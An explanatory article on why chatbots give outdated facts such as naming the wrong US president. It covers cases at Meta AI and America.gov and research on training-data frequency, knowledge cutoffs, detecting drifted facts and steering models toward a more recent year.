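# Correcting outdated facts in deployed language models: the case of "who is the president?"

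## How a chatbot comes to name the wrong president

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model on text gathered up to a certain date and then serve it to the public for months or years. In that time, officeholders and company owners change, and some of the chatbot's answers become false even though the model has stayed the same. An *outdated answer* is one that was once true but is no longer true when somebody asks the question. The usual example is the name of the president of the United States.

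In January 2025, Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, named the wrong president. Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden on Monday 20 January. Reuters reported in *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025) that it asked the chatbot to name the president that Thursday. The chatbot replied that "the current president of the United States is Joe Biden", but added that "Donald Trump was sworn in as the president on January 20, 2025".

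A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta had responded with a "site event", or SEV, the company's internal emergency procedure. Meta's *Improving Reliability through Data-driven Engineering and Culture Changes*, an article by engineers in its advertising business, defines site events as failures that measurably affect the business, and grades them by the disruption they cause. In the routine it describes, a team detects the fault, traces it to a cause such as a recent launch or a failing upstream system, and reverts the change. This routine is poorly suited to an outdated answer. Meta had no earlier version of the chatbot that would have answered correctly, because the same reply would have been right on the Sunday before the inauguration.

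It is unclear what Meta did instead. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that all generative AI systems sometimes return outdated results, and did not comment on any emergency procedure. Reuters did not report what the engineers changed or when the chatbot began giving the right answer.

An earlier case shows some of the options. Meta AI gave unreliable answers about the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024. Kaplan (2024), writing for Meta in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, explained that the company first programmed the chatbot to decline all questions about the shooting and later updated its responses. Meta therefore used at least two kinds of patch (a correction to a released system for a known fault) within weeks of each other. In a small number of cases, the chatbot still gave wrong answers, sometimes asserting that the shooting had never happened.

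Newer systems still make the mistake. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that the chatbot had called the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump", twenty months into his second term. Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) that the chatbot soon stopped answering some political questions. It had also contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, so it is unclear whether calling him a former president contributed to the change.

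### Between the question and the answer

Such an answer stems from how developers build a model. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the *weights*, the numbers inside the model, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Text about American politics is full of phrases like "President Biden said", each of which changes the weights. The text also contains the dates of each presidency, but pretraining doesn't build a table of office-holders in which a new name replaces the old one. Sentences from 2015, 2019 and 2023 all affect the same weights, so a name's frequency matters as well as its recency.

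A pretrained model only continues text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then reinforce the replies that human or automatic judges prefer. This also changes the weights, but uses far less text than pretraining. The weights stop changing at release. The model's *stored knowledge* is what it can answer from the weights alone, and its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which it has no training data. Some developers also publish a "reliable cutoff", often some months earlier, up to which they trust the model's answers. One reason for the gap is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data contains much less about the last months before the cutoff.

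When a user types "who is the president?", software assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model reads for that one answer. The context begins with the *system prompt*, text that the developer places before every conversation and that the model treats as instructions, followed by the user's conversation. Some chatbots also search the web, for every question or only for some, and add the results to the context. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model does not change a token once it is in the reply.

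These mechanics suggest how Meta AI came to give two names. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cutoff of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, at December 2023. Reuters did not report which model the chatbot used, but if it was from that generation, its weights held nothing about the inauguration or the election before it. In that case, Biden's name came from stored knowledge, and the swearing-in must have come from the context, probably from a search result. The reply did introduce it as "the most recent information available". Once the model had written "Joe" in the first sentence, "Biden" was almost certain to follow, so the newer fact could only go into a second sentence. Researchers call such a disagreement between the context and a model's stored knowledge a *context-memory conflict*.

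A developer can try to correct the answer at any of these points. Adding newer text to the pretraining data helps only the next model. *Fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, changes the weights much sooner. *Weight editing*, a narrower technique, calculates which small part of the weights to alter so that one stored fact changes. Other corrections leave the weights alone. The developer can write the president's name into the system prompt, which takes effect with the next conversation, or have the chatbot search the web before it answers. Ordinary software around the model can also intercept a question and return a fixed reply. The refusal that Meta introduced in July 2024 may have worked this way or through an instruction in the system prompt, since Kaplan's word "programmed" could describe either.

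### Outdated answers and invented ones

A chatbot may name the wrong president because its training ended before the office changed hands. It may also name the old president despite having the change in its training data, or name somebody who never held the office. Popular accounts tend to explain only the first case. Hart (2026), for example, in *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong*, describes the chatbot as stuck with yesterday's newspaper.

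Elbadry and colleagues treat a fact about who holds an office as a timeline of holders, each with a first and a last day. The right answer at any moment is the holder whose term includes it. A wrong answer is outdated if the person's term is over and invented if the name appears nowhere on the timeline. The fact has *drifted* for a given model if the person who held the office at the model's cutoff no longer holds it.

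The researchers took timelines for 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The facts were of four types: heads of government (including state governors), head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and asked them of six openly available models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. A program compared each reply with the timeline and the model's cutoff. The examples below come from Llama 2, the model with the earliest cutoff, and the last column gives totals for all six models.

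| Category | Holder changed after the cutoff? | The model names | Example | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 9B | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | the right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney | 279 | 763 | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | someone who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba instead of Sharp | 130 | 545 | 1,903 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | the holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf instead of Shapiro | 165 | 56 | 396 |
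| Stale recall | Yes | someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique | 190 | 71 | 454 |
| Confabulation | Yes | nobody on the timeline | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić instead of Jelavić | 864 | 135 | 2,139 |

The newspaper comparison describes the obsolete-current answer. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania when Llama 2's training data ended, so the weights could not contain his successor, who took office in January 2023. An anachronism has a different cause, because the right answer dates from before the cutoff. Sharp already owned Dynabook during the period covered by Llama 2's training data, but the model still answered Toshiba. Stale recall combines the two failures. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach in Paris, although he had left before the cutoff. It missed the changes after its training and also failed to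 give the most recent coach that its data could have contained.

Training on newer data should correct an obsolete-current answer, but it may not correct an anachronism, because the earlier data may already have included the right holder. The counts are noisy but consistent with this. Gemma 2 9B, whose cutoff is 21 months later than Llama 2's, gave about a third as many obsolete-current answers and four times as many anachronisms. Part of the rise in anachronisms occurred because Gemma 2 9B gave more names that appear somewhere on the timelines, both right and wrong, whereas Llama 2 tended to invent names.

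The total of 1,903 anachronisms is an upper limit on the error that matters for the president question. Many of the questions ask about the past, and the rule counts any wrong holder whose term ended before the cutoff. It therefore treats a model that names the 2018 holder when asked about 2012 the same as a model that names a former president as the current one.

When a fact had changed, the models' more common error was to invent an answer. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the three drifted categories did not name anyone on the timeline. Most of the other errors, more than 12,000 answers, concerned facts that had not changed, and the researchers used that group only to balance their data. The models are small, with at most nine billion weights, and many of the questions concern people as little known as the coach of a Croatian football club. The presidency gets far more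 coverage, so a chatbot that gets it wrong is much more likely to name a real former president than to invent one. The categories in the table still apply to the presidency, but the proportions are probably different.

The categories also cannot fully explain why a particular answer is wrong. The training data may contain little text about a change, even if it happened before the cutoff. A model may also give the right name under one wording of the question and the old name under another. The study categorized each answer using only one wording, so its table does not distinguish a fact that the model can give only when asked in the right way from one that it cannot give at all.

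### How well outdated answers can be detected

Outdated answers are hard for developers to detect because the model shows little uncertainty when it gives them. The usual sign of an invented answer is that the model spreads its probability over many tokens, or gives different names when asked several times. When its answer is outdated, the model returns the same old name on each attempt. Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty, but this missed 55% of stale-recall answers. In 31% of them, the model was more confident than in its median correct answer.

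They compared detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question about a changed fact than to one about an unchanged fact. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Methods that look only at the model's output averaged between 0.49 and 0.54. Existing methods that read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while producing an answer, scored only slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.56, because their designers had built them to measure correctness or uncertainty.

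The researchers then trained a detector of their own, a *linear probe*, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state into a score. They used facts labelled as changed or unchanged for training and tested the probe on other facts. On questions about years after the cutoff, it averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.80 on Gemma 2 9B to 0.93 on Mistral. With all years included, it scored 0.94 or more on every model, but partly by picking up the year in the question.

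A much simpler method did surprisingly well. It uses no model at all, only the office's record: if the holder changed on average ρ times a year before the cutoff τ, the score for a question about year t is

s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ)).

An office that changed hands twice in the ten years before the cutoff has ρ = 0.2, and three years after the cutoff it scores 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 0.45. On the 92% of questions where the office had changed hands at least once before the cutoff, this formula reached 0.71, well above every method based on confidence, while the probe reached 0.91. For heads of government, the formula reached 0.79 and the probe 0.93. The formula is cruder than necessary for the American presidency because, barring death, resignation or removal, the office changes hands only on 20 January after an election, a date developers can put in a calendar.

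A model can hold no memory of an event after its cutoff, so it is unclear what the probe detects. It might respond to features of the question, such as how famous the office is. To test this, the researchers took facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models and asked both models identical questions. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8% of comparisons, so the signal depends at least partly on the model. The researchers do not establish which aspect of training produces it.

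Inside the network, outdated and invented answers build up over the layers in nearly the same pattern (correlations from 0.82 to almost 1), which helps explain why the output shows so little about which kind of answer it is. A second probe, on the hidden states, could still distinguish outdated answers from invented ones, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99.

When the researchers allowed a lookup for one question in five, choosing questions with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the formula, 45% for an uncertainty measure, and 20% for random choice. Their simulation supplied the correct answer at every lookup, which a real search engine would not always do. The probe only flags questions and cannot supply the new name. It also needs access to hidden states, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have, and the researchers have not yet tried it on larger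 models.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model's training data end in June 2025 and a user asks in December 2026 who the president is. The model correctly answers Trump. By the definition, the answer is not outdated, and it would count as stable-correct in the table. But the model relied on stored knowledge that nobody had checked against the present, just as a model with a 2023 cutoff does when it answers Biden. Its answer is correct because the office has not changed hands since the cutoff. After Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, the same weights will presumably still produce his name. A correct answer to the president question is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is up to date, and a proper test has to ask about something that changed after the cutoff.

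Because Trump returned to office, a model whose data end in 2020 would correctly name him as president in December 2026, although the presidency has changed hands twice in between. Drift is defined by comparing the officeholder at the cutoff with the current one, so this case doesn't count as drift. Asking the same model who the vice-president is would show that it was right by luck, because it would answer Mike Pence.

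The other hard case is Meta AI's actual reply, which named both men. The definition of an outdated answer works for a single statement, but this reply made two. It said that Biden was the current president, which had been false for three days, and that Trump had been sworn in, which was true. An automatic check that only searched for Trump's name would have passed it. The grading program of Elbadry and colleagues might have gone wrong in another way. It treats an ambiguous match as no match and counts no match as invention, although neither name was invented. The program also reads only the first 25 tokens of a reply, so it would have cut Meta AI's off at about the point where Trump's name appears.

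It seems more sensible to grade the statement that answers the question. The user asked who the president is and the reply said Biden, so the answer was outdated. The reply's second sentence still matters for fixing the error. Reports of the inauguration had very probably reached the model through its context by then. If so, supplying the newer fact was not enough to stop the model from putting the older name first.

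## Why a more frequent fact can beat a later one

Some outdated answers were already wrong when the model's training data ended. Llama 2, for example, named Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook. This probably happens because the older fact appears more often in the training data. Pretraining pushes the probability a model gives each continuation towards that continuation's share in the text, and someone who held an office for years usually appears in far more sentences than a successor who has held it for a few months.

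### From counts to answers

For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token given the text before it. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the average of these losses, called the *cross-entropy*.

Suppose the text contains 1,200 sentences that begin "The president of the United States is". In 900 of them the next word is the name of one president, and in the other 300 it is the name of the successor. If the model gives the first name probability p and the second 1 − p, the total loss is

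L(p) = −900 ln p − 300 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −900/p + 300/(1 − p), which is zero when 900(1 − p) = 300p, so the best value is p = 0.75. With more than two names, the best probability for each name is likewise its share of the sentences. A model that put 99% on the successor, because the successor holds the office now, would have an average loss of 3.46 per sentence, compared with 0.56 at p = 0.75. The formula doesn't take into account when each sentence was written. Each of the 900 sentences was true at the time, and it remains a valid training target after the handover.

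The model then assigns a 75% probability to the old name and 25% to the new one. How often users see the new name depends on how the software picks a token. If it always picks the most likely one, everyone who asks gets the former president's name. Many chatbots instead sample at random from the probabilities after adjusting them with a setting called *temperature* (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the old name appears in 75% of replies, and at T = 0.5, it appears in 90%.

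A date in the prompt changes which sentences are relevant. The 1,200 sentences might divide like this:

| The sentence states | First president | Successor | Successor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a year before the handover | 430 | 0 | 0% |
| a year after the handover | 20 | 150 | 88% |
| no year | 450 | 150 | 25% |
| All sentences | 900 | 300 | 25% |

A question with no year resembles the sentences with no year, so the old name is three times as likely as the successor's. A question that begins with a year after the handover resembles the second row, where 150 of the 170 sentences name the successor. (The other 20 might come from writers who kept using the old title.) If the model always chooses the most likely word, adding the year makes it name the successor every time, without any change to its weights.

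This calculation describes what training pushes a model towards, but a model of limited size only approximates it. A real model uses shared weights for similar sentences, not a separate tally for each opening phrase, so text about other presidents and other countries also affects the result.

Experiments support the general link between frequency and recall, with exceptions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occur in a training corpus and found that frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall them. The link appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot between checkpoints, and concluded that frequency alone does not determine this. The stage of training at which a fact appears may also matter, and the model learned the highest percentage of facts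 in the last 20,000 steps. Text seen late in training is not necessarily recent, since developers usually shuffle old and new text together. In other experiments, the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, and researchers record which version the model gives. Models tend to stick to the memorised version more when the fact is frequent, but *Memory vs. Context* (2026) found that the effect of frequency varies across some models.

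These studies mostly test whether a model can recall a fact at all. For the narrower question of which of two competing stored facts a model recalls, the evidence comes from dates.

### Why the last months before a cutoff are thin

A knowledge cutoff suggests that a model's data cover every month up to that date about equally well. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this on models whose training data are public or at least described. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so it is low for text that resembles what the model trained on. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

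RedPajama, an open model, had an effective cutoff around the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. When researchers searched that data, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, most of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 still collects pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other sites. Falcon RW's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own domain, but copies on other sites remained, and the model fitted the Wikipedia of January 2020 best, three years before the last crawl in its training data.

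Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions have had more time to spread, so more of their duplicates remain in the training data.

One comparison in the study is close to a direct experiment on frequency. The Pile, an older training set, contains a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, which its makers deliberately included three times. Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, has a sharp minimum of perplexity in that month. A second version of Pythia, trained on a deduplicated Pile without the extra copies, has a blunter and earlier minimum. Removing the repeats made older copies from the web count for more, which left the model less up to date.

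For news articles, however, the effective and reported cutoffs agreed. Perplexity on *New York Times* articles sorted by month began to rise in early 2020, just when the crawls in the Pile stopped. A news article keeps its original date and has no later version to replace it. Articles about a new president's inauguration therefore enter the data alongside several years of articles about the previous president, which remain there.

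Training data also contains less retrospective writing about the last months before a cutoff than about older periods. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) gives weak support for this effect: 30 open models answered quiz questions about older periods better than questions about recent ones. But a language model assigned the questions to periods, and the models were also weak on celebrities, music and films, so the subject of the questions may explain part of the difference.

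### Bringing out the newer fact

If the newer fact is in the weights but has a lower probability, it should be possible to make the model produce that fact without supplying it. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to try this on a large scale. The models it used are now old, but no earlier work had shown the effect as clearly.

The researchers built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables with a column for dates, such as lists of prize-winners or office-holders. Each question had at least five different right answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 worded the questions, and the answers came from the tables. When the researchers checked 200 questions by hand, 185 were sound. They then put 9,000 of the questions to Llama 2 without mentioning any year, and compared each reply with the right answer for every year since 2000. They scored each comparison using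 F1, which measures word overlap between the reply and the right answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched those from 2019. The researchers then tried three methods of *temporal alignment*, which means making a model answer from its knowledge of one chosen time, in this case 2022. The first added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples answered as of that year. The second fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers and no dates in the text. The third, adaptive fine-tuning, used the most recent answer the model could already produce for each training question. The table shows the results for the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights.

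| Method | Score on 2022 answers | Score on 2021 answers | Score on the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%, and the prompt raised it by nearly as much. The last column scores each reply against the year whose answer fits it best, so it measures how often the model gives an answer that was correct at some time. This score hardly changed, which means the model gave about as many historically correct answers as before, but more of them were correct for 2022.

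The prompt can't have taught the model new facts, since it left the weights unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that fine-tuning didn't either. No Wikipedia page supplied both training and test questions, and the gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. The best training set consisted of questions that the model could already answer when given the year, so training on them was unlikely to add new facts. Training on the same kind of question with answers from random years did not move the model towards the present, so practice with the format was not enough to produce the gain. The gain was largest on popular subjects, about which the model already had the most information.

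The researchers also fine-tuned the model towards other years. It did best when they aligned it to 2019, and its score for 2010 rose to 2.8 times the original. Both 2010 and 2015 worked better as targets than 2022. This would fit the frequency account if there was less text for 2022 than for the other years.

Scores stayed low despite the gains. After fine-tuning, the model reached 27.9 out of 100 for 2022, about half its score for the best-fitting year. Alignment cannot produce an answer that the weights do not contain, and the training data did not cover the last quarter of 2022. F1 is also a generous measure. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) point out in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* that when the right answer is a year such as 2022, a wrong answer giving almost any other year in this century still scores about half.

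Govindan and colleagues got a similar effect by changing the model's hidden states while it ran. They first passed a short text such as "2022" through Llama 2 and recorded the hidden state at a chosen layer. Then they asked an ordinary question and added the recorded numbers, multiplied by a coefficient, to the hidden state at the same layer:

h′ = h + c · v(2022).

The variant that worked best on the largest model also subtracted a smaller multiple of the state for the word "recent" and repeated the addition over about seventeen layers. When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the smallest Llama 2 answered Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. It answered Fumio Kishida when the 2022 numbers were added. Those numbers came from a year and contained nothing about Japan, so Kishida's name must have come from the model's weights.

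On 1,000 selected questions, steering the largest model to 2021 raised its score from 23.9 to 34.5, a gain of 44%. Writing the year into the question raised it only to 29.7. The researchers had picked questions that the smallest Llama 2 already answered fairly well, which makes the result look better. On the full set of 9,000 questions, for 2022, the largest model scored 13.0 with no help, 16.0 with the year in the question, 17.7 after fine-tuning and 19.1 with steering. Steering's lead over fine-tuning may not be real, since the researchers lacked the hardware to fine-tune all the weights of that model and used a less demanding method.

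The results for heads of government show that models don't always favour older facts. When given no date, the smallest model scored 18.4 for 2010, 28.9 for 2015 and 52.3 for 2020, so its answers leaned towards the latest year tested. For prominent political offices, the pull towards the past may appear only close to the cutoff. The data ended in 2020, too early to show whether it did.

### How often an older name wins

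Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined single changes of office and gave the problem a strict definition. A model has a *parametric temporal conflict* over an office if it gives the older holder the higher probability when the question is plain, and the newer holder the higher probability when the question states a date in the newer holder's term. ("Parametric" refers to the weights, which researchers also call parameters.)

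The researchers took 8,746 changes between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open models that had only been pretrained. For each change, they computed the average log-probability per token of the old and new names, once after a question such as "Who is the president of France?" and once after the same question with "As of" and a date added. To exclude facts a model had never learned, they kept a change only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 in the dated version, or about 5% per token.

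| Model | Older name ahead, all changes | Changes kept | Conflicts among those kept | Restored by a date prefix | Restored by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53% | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The older name was ahead for more than half of all the changes. The figures of 4.1 to 10.3% are lower because they count only the cases, among the changes kept, in which adding a date to the question also reversed the result. The date reversed roughly one in seven of the older name's wins in Llama 3.1 8B, and fewer than one in twenty in the smallest model. In the remaining cases, the model may never have learned the newer name, or the date may have been too weak a cue. Many of the questions concern minor clubs and organisations,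 where the model's choice between two unfamiliar names is probably close to random.

The recovery figures need similar caution, because the researchers defined a conflict as a case that a dated question reverses. A date prefix, such as "In 2022:" before the question, restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. A high figure was therefore to be expected, and it shows that a second, shorter wording also reverses most conflicts. The last column is more informative, since the instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact restored the newer name in only 15 to 42% of cases. By the counting argument, this may be because writers in every year call their own president the current one, so the word "current" does not single out sentences from a particular year the way a date does.

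These low conflict rates are consistent with the frequency account, which predicts that the older name will win only where it appears in more text. A successor who took office in 2012 had a decade of coverage before these models' cutoffs, so the newer name should win. Changes close to the cutoff should cause the most conflicts. In the three larger models, conflicts did peak for changes in 2020 and 2021, and Llama 3.1, which has the latest cutoff, still had many for 2022 to 2024. Conflicts were also most common for heads of state, offices for which a model is likely to have learned both names, reaching 23.5% of the changes in Llama 3.1.

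This evidence is indirect, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not count how often each name occurs in the training data. Still, their comparison of models suggests that the data matter more than the design. Mistral and Llama 3.1 come from different companies but had conflicts over 193 of the same changes, while the two Qwen models, which are built alike, shared only 38. Part of that gap is because the smallest model had few conflicts to share.

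The researchers also copied the hidden state at the last token of a dated question into the run for the undated one. The newer name then won in 72 to 85% of conflicts at the most effective layer, which was always in the upper part of the network. Adding a single fixed direction, calculated from the average difference between dated and undated runs, made the newer name win in 29 to 62% of conflicts. Even a random direction of the same size did so in 18 to 31%, so some of the older names must have been only narrowly ahead.

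These results come from small models and concern only the probabilities of two given names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the replies often named nobody, and no method reliably produced the newer holder. The best evidence on finished chatbots concerns Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province an old address now belongs to. At least 20 of the models had learned of the reform. Of these, 14 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions, and adding only a date raised this share to as much as 100%. The effect therefore also appears in current systems and in complete answers.

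The effect is also far stronger for the provinces than for changes of office, perhaps because there were decades of text about the old provinces and only months of text about the new ones. Phan and Nguyen suggest much the same, but they did not measure the training data either. They add that a question mentioning an abolished district could be read as asking about the old map, which might excuse some of the old answers. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take a model with public training data, count the sentences supporting the old and new answers, and check whether the ratio predicts which one the model gives.

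### A president who had held the office before

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 does not fit the counting argument well. Training text usually has almost no sentences that call a new president "president", but "President Trump" was already a common phrase from his first term. Suppose the text contains 900 sentences from 2017 to 2021 that call Trump president, 900 that call Joe Biden president, and 100 from the first weeks of Trump's second term. Trump then leads by 1,000 to 900, so a model should answer an undated question correctly, though partly because of sentences about his first term.

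Anthropic did not rely on training data alone to tell its Claude 4 models who was president. The system prompt it published for them in May 2025 stated who had won the election and who was president. According to Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the models' training data ran to March 2025, so it should have included the inauguration.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, proposed a different explanation. For most of the time that companies had been training such models, Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and the models "got very good at saying that he hadn't". A statement that Trump won in 2024 looks very similar to that false claim. Willison went further in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), writing that without the note, the model would have denied that Trump was president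 because of its cutoff combined with what it had learned about 2020.

The model could have learned the denial in two ways. News reports and fact-checks from late 2020 onwards repeat many times that Trump lost, which makes a denial a likely continuation of a sentence about Trump winning an election. Post-training could have added to this if human or automatic judges rewarded replies that rejected the false claim. If the denial came from the news reports and fact-checks, Willison's explanation is also about frequency, but of a correction rather than a name.

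The counting argument can also be repaired without relying on denials. From 2021 to 2024, most text about Trump as an office-holder used the phrase "former president". If a model places the question in 2024 or early 2025, sentences from Trump's first term no longer count, and Biden again leads by a wide margin. The answer then depends on which year the model assumes.

The known cases do not settle whether the error comes from thin coverage of the later fact or from a learned denial. Meta AI's reply in January 2025 named Biden as president but also reported Trump's swearing-in, which does not look like a learned denial. The chatbot on America.gov called Trump a former president and contradicted his claim about 2020, which is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic dropped its note with Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026. If post-training still teaches the model to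 reject the claim about 2020, a learned denial should have persisted despite the newer data, and the note would still be needed. Its removal is therefore slight evidence for thin coverage. But Willison infers the reason for the removal from the cutoff date, and Anthropic may also have changed its post-training.

Willison reports no experiment on either occasion, though several would be easy to run on a model whose training data end soon after the inauguration, with the system prompt left empty. One would compare the model's answer to "Who is the president?" with its response to a user's statement that Trump won the election. If the problem is thin coverage in the training data, the model should fail on both. If the model has learned to deny the claim, it should fail mostly on the statement. Another experiment would begin the question with "As of March 2025". The date would restore the right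 name if older sentences were merely in the majority, but it would help less against a trained habit of contradicting the claim. Running the same questions on the model before and after post-training would show at which stage the habit arose.

Another test is to ask models about a politician who returned to office without having disputed an earlier defeat. Donald Tusk became prime minister of Poland for the second time in December 2023, nine years after leaving the post, so training data ending in June 2024 would cover about six months of his second period in office. If models trained on such data often name Tusk's predecessor, Mateusz Morawiecki, as the current prime minister, but answer correctly when given the date, then thin coverage is enough to explain a wrong answer about a returning leader. If they name Tusk correctly but fail on Trump at a similar distance from the cutoff, Willison's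 explanation becomes much more plausible.

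## What a model takes the current year to be

The correct answer to "Who is the president?" depends on when the question is asked, but the question doesn't give a date. A person fills in the current date without noticing. A language model has no clock and no other internal measure of how long ago its training ended, so it has to get the date from text in its context or from patterns it learned in training.

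Some developers put the current date in the model's context. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and got back "2025-08-15". He had written no system prompt, so OpenAI must have added the date. When he added a system prompt asking for French, the model still gave the date, in French. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes what appears to be the hidden text, which gives a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and, on the next line, the current date. From these, a model could in principle infer that its weights lack ten months of news.

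Without such a line, a model can rely only on its weights. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured which year the weights indicate and tried to change it.

### The stated year and the implied year

The obvious way to measure what year a model takes it to be is to ask. The researchers wrote ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and a request for a story that opens with the current year. They took the model's most probable year for each prompt and averaged the ten. For models with no post-training, they used openings for the model to complete, such as "Today, the year is". The average is the model's stated year, which the researchers call the "declarative current year".

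Their other measure relies on grammar. After "In 1960 there", the likeliest next word is "was". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to be "will". The *implied year* (the paper's "associative current year") is the first year y for which

p(was, were | "In y there") < p(is, are, will | "In y there").

These five words received more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested. The prompt isn't a question about the present, so the measure detects an assumption about the date that the model never has to state. Other sentences showed a similar shift, including ones like "The mood was celebratory in 2019", where the verb comes before the year.

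In a test of 13 pretrained models with cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023, the implied current year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. Four models gave the cutoff year, seven were off by one year and two were off by two, nearly always too early. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although one model then gave January 2029.

On the same models, the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years. This comparison slightly favors the tense measure, because their method identifies the version of Wikipedia that a model fits best, not the model's official cutoff.

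### Where in training each year arises

Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this question using OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Its pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected text. After the first stage, the implied year was 2021 in the model with one billion weights and 2022 in the model with seven billion. After the second, it was 2023 and 2024, respectively. The implied year stayed fairly level within each stage and persisted through post-training.

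The researchers also counted how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in samples of the data. The counts alone imply 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, close to the years the models gave. The models' years therefore seem to come from frequencies in the data, like the names in the previous section. People keep writing "In 2019 there was" indefinitely, but they stop writing about 2019 as the future once it arrives.

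A consistent answer appears only in post-training. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model gave different years in response to the ten prompts, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years, and each answer had a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with a probability of about 60%. The most common year in those conversations was 2023.

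To test whether those examples set the year, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on altered copies of them. In one copy they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. The model still gave a single year, but it was 2021. In other copies they added a constant to every four-digit number, and the model's answer shifted by the same amount. When they added 200, the model gave 2223. Learning to answer questions makes a model give one consistent year, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

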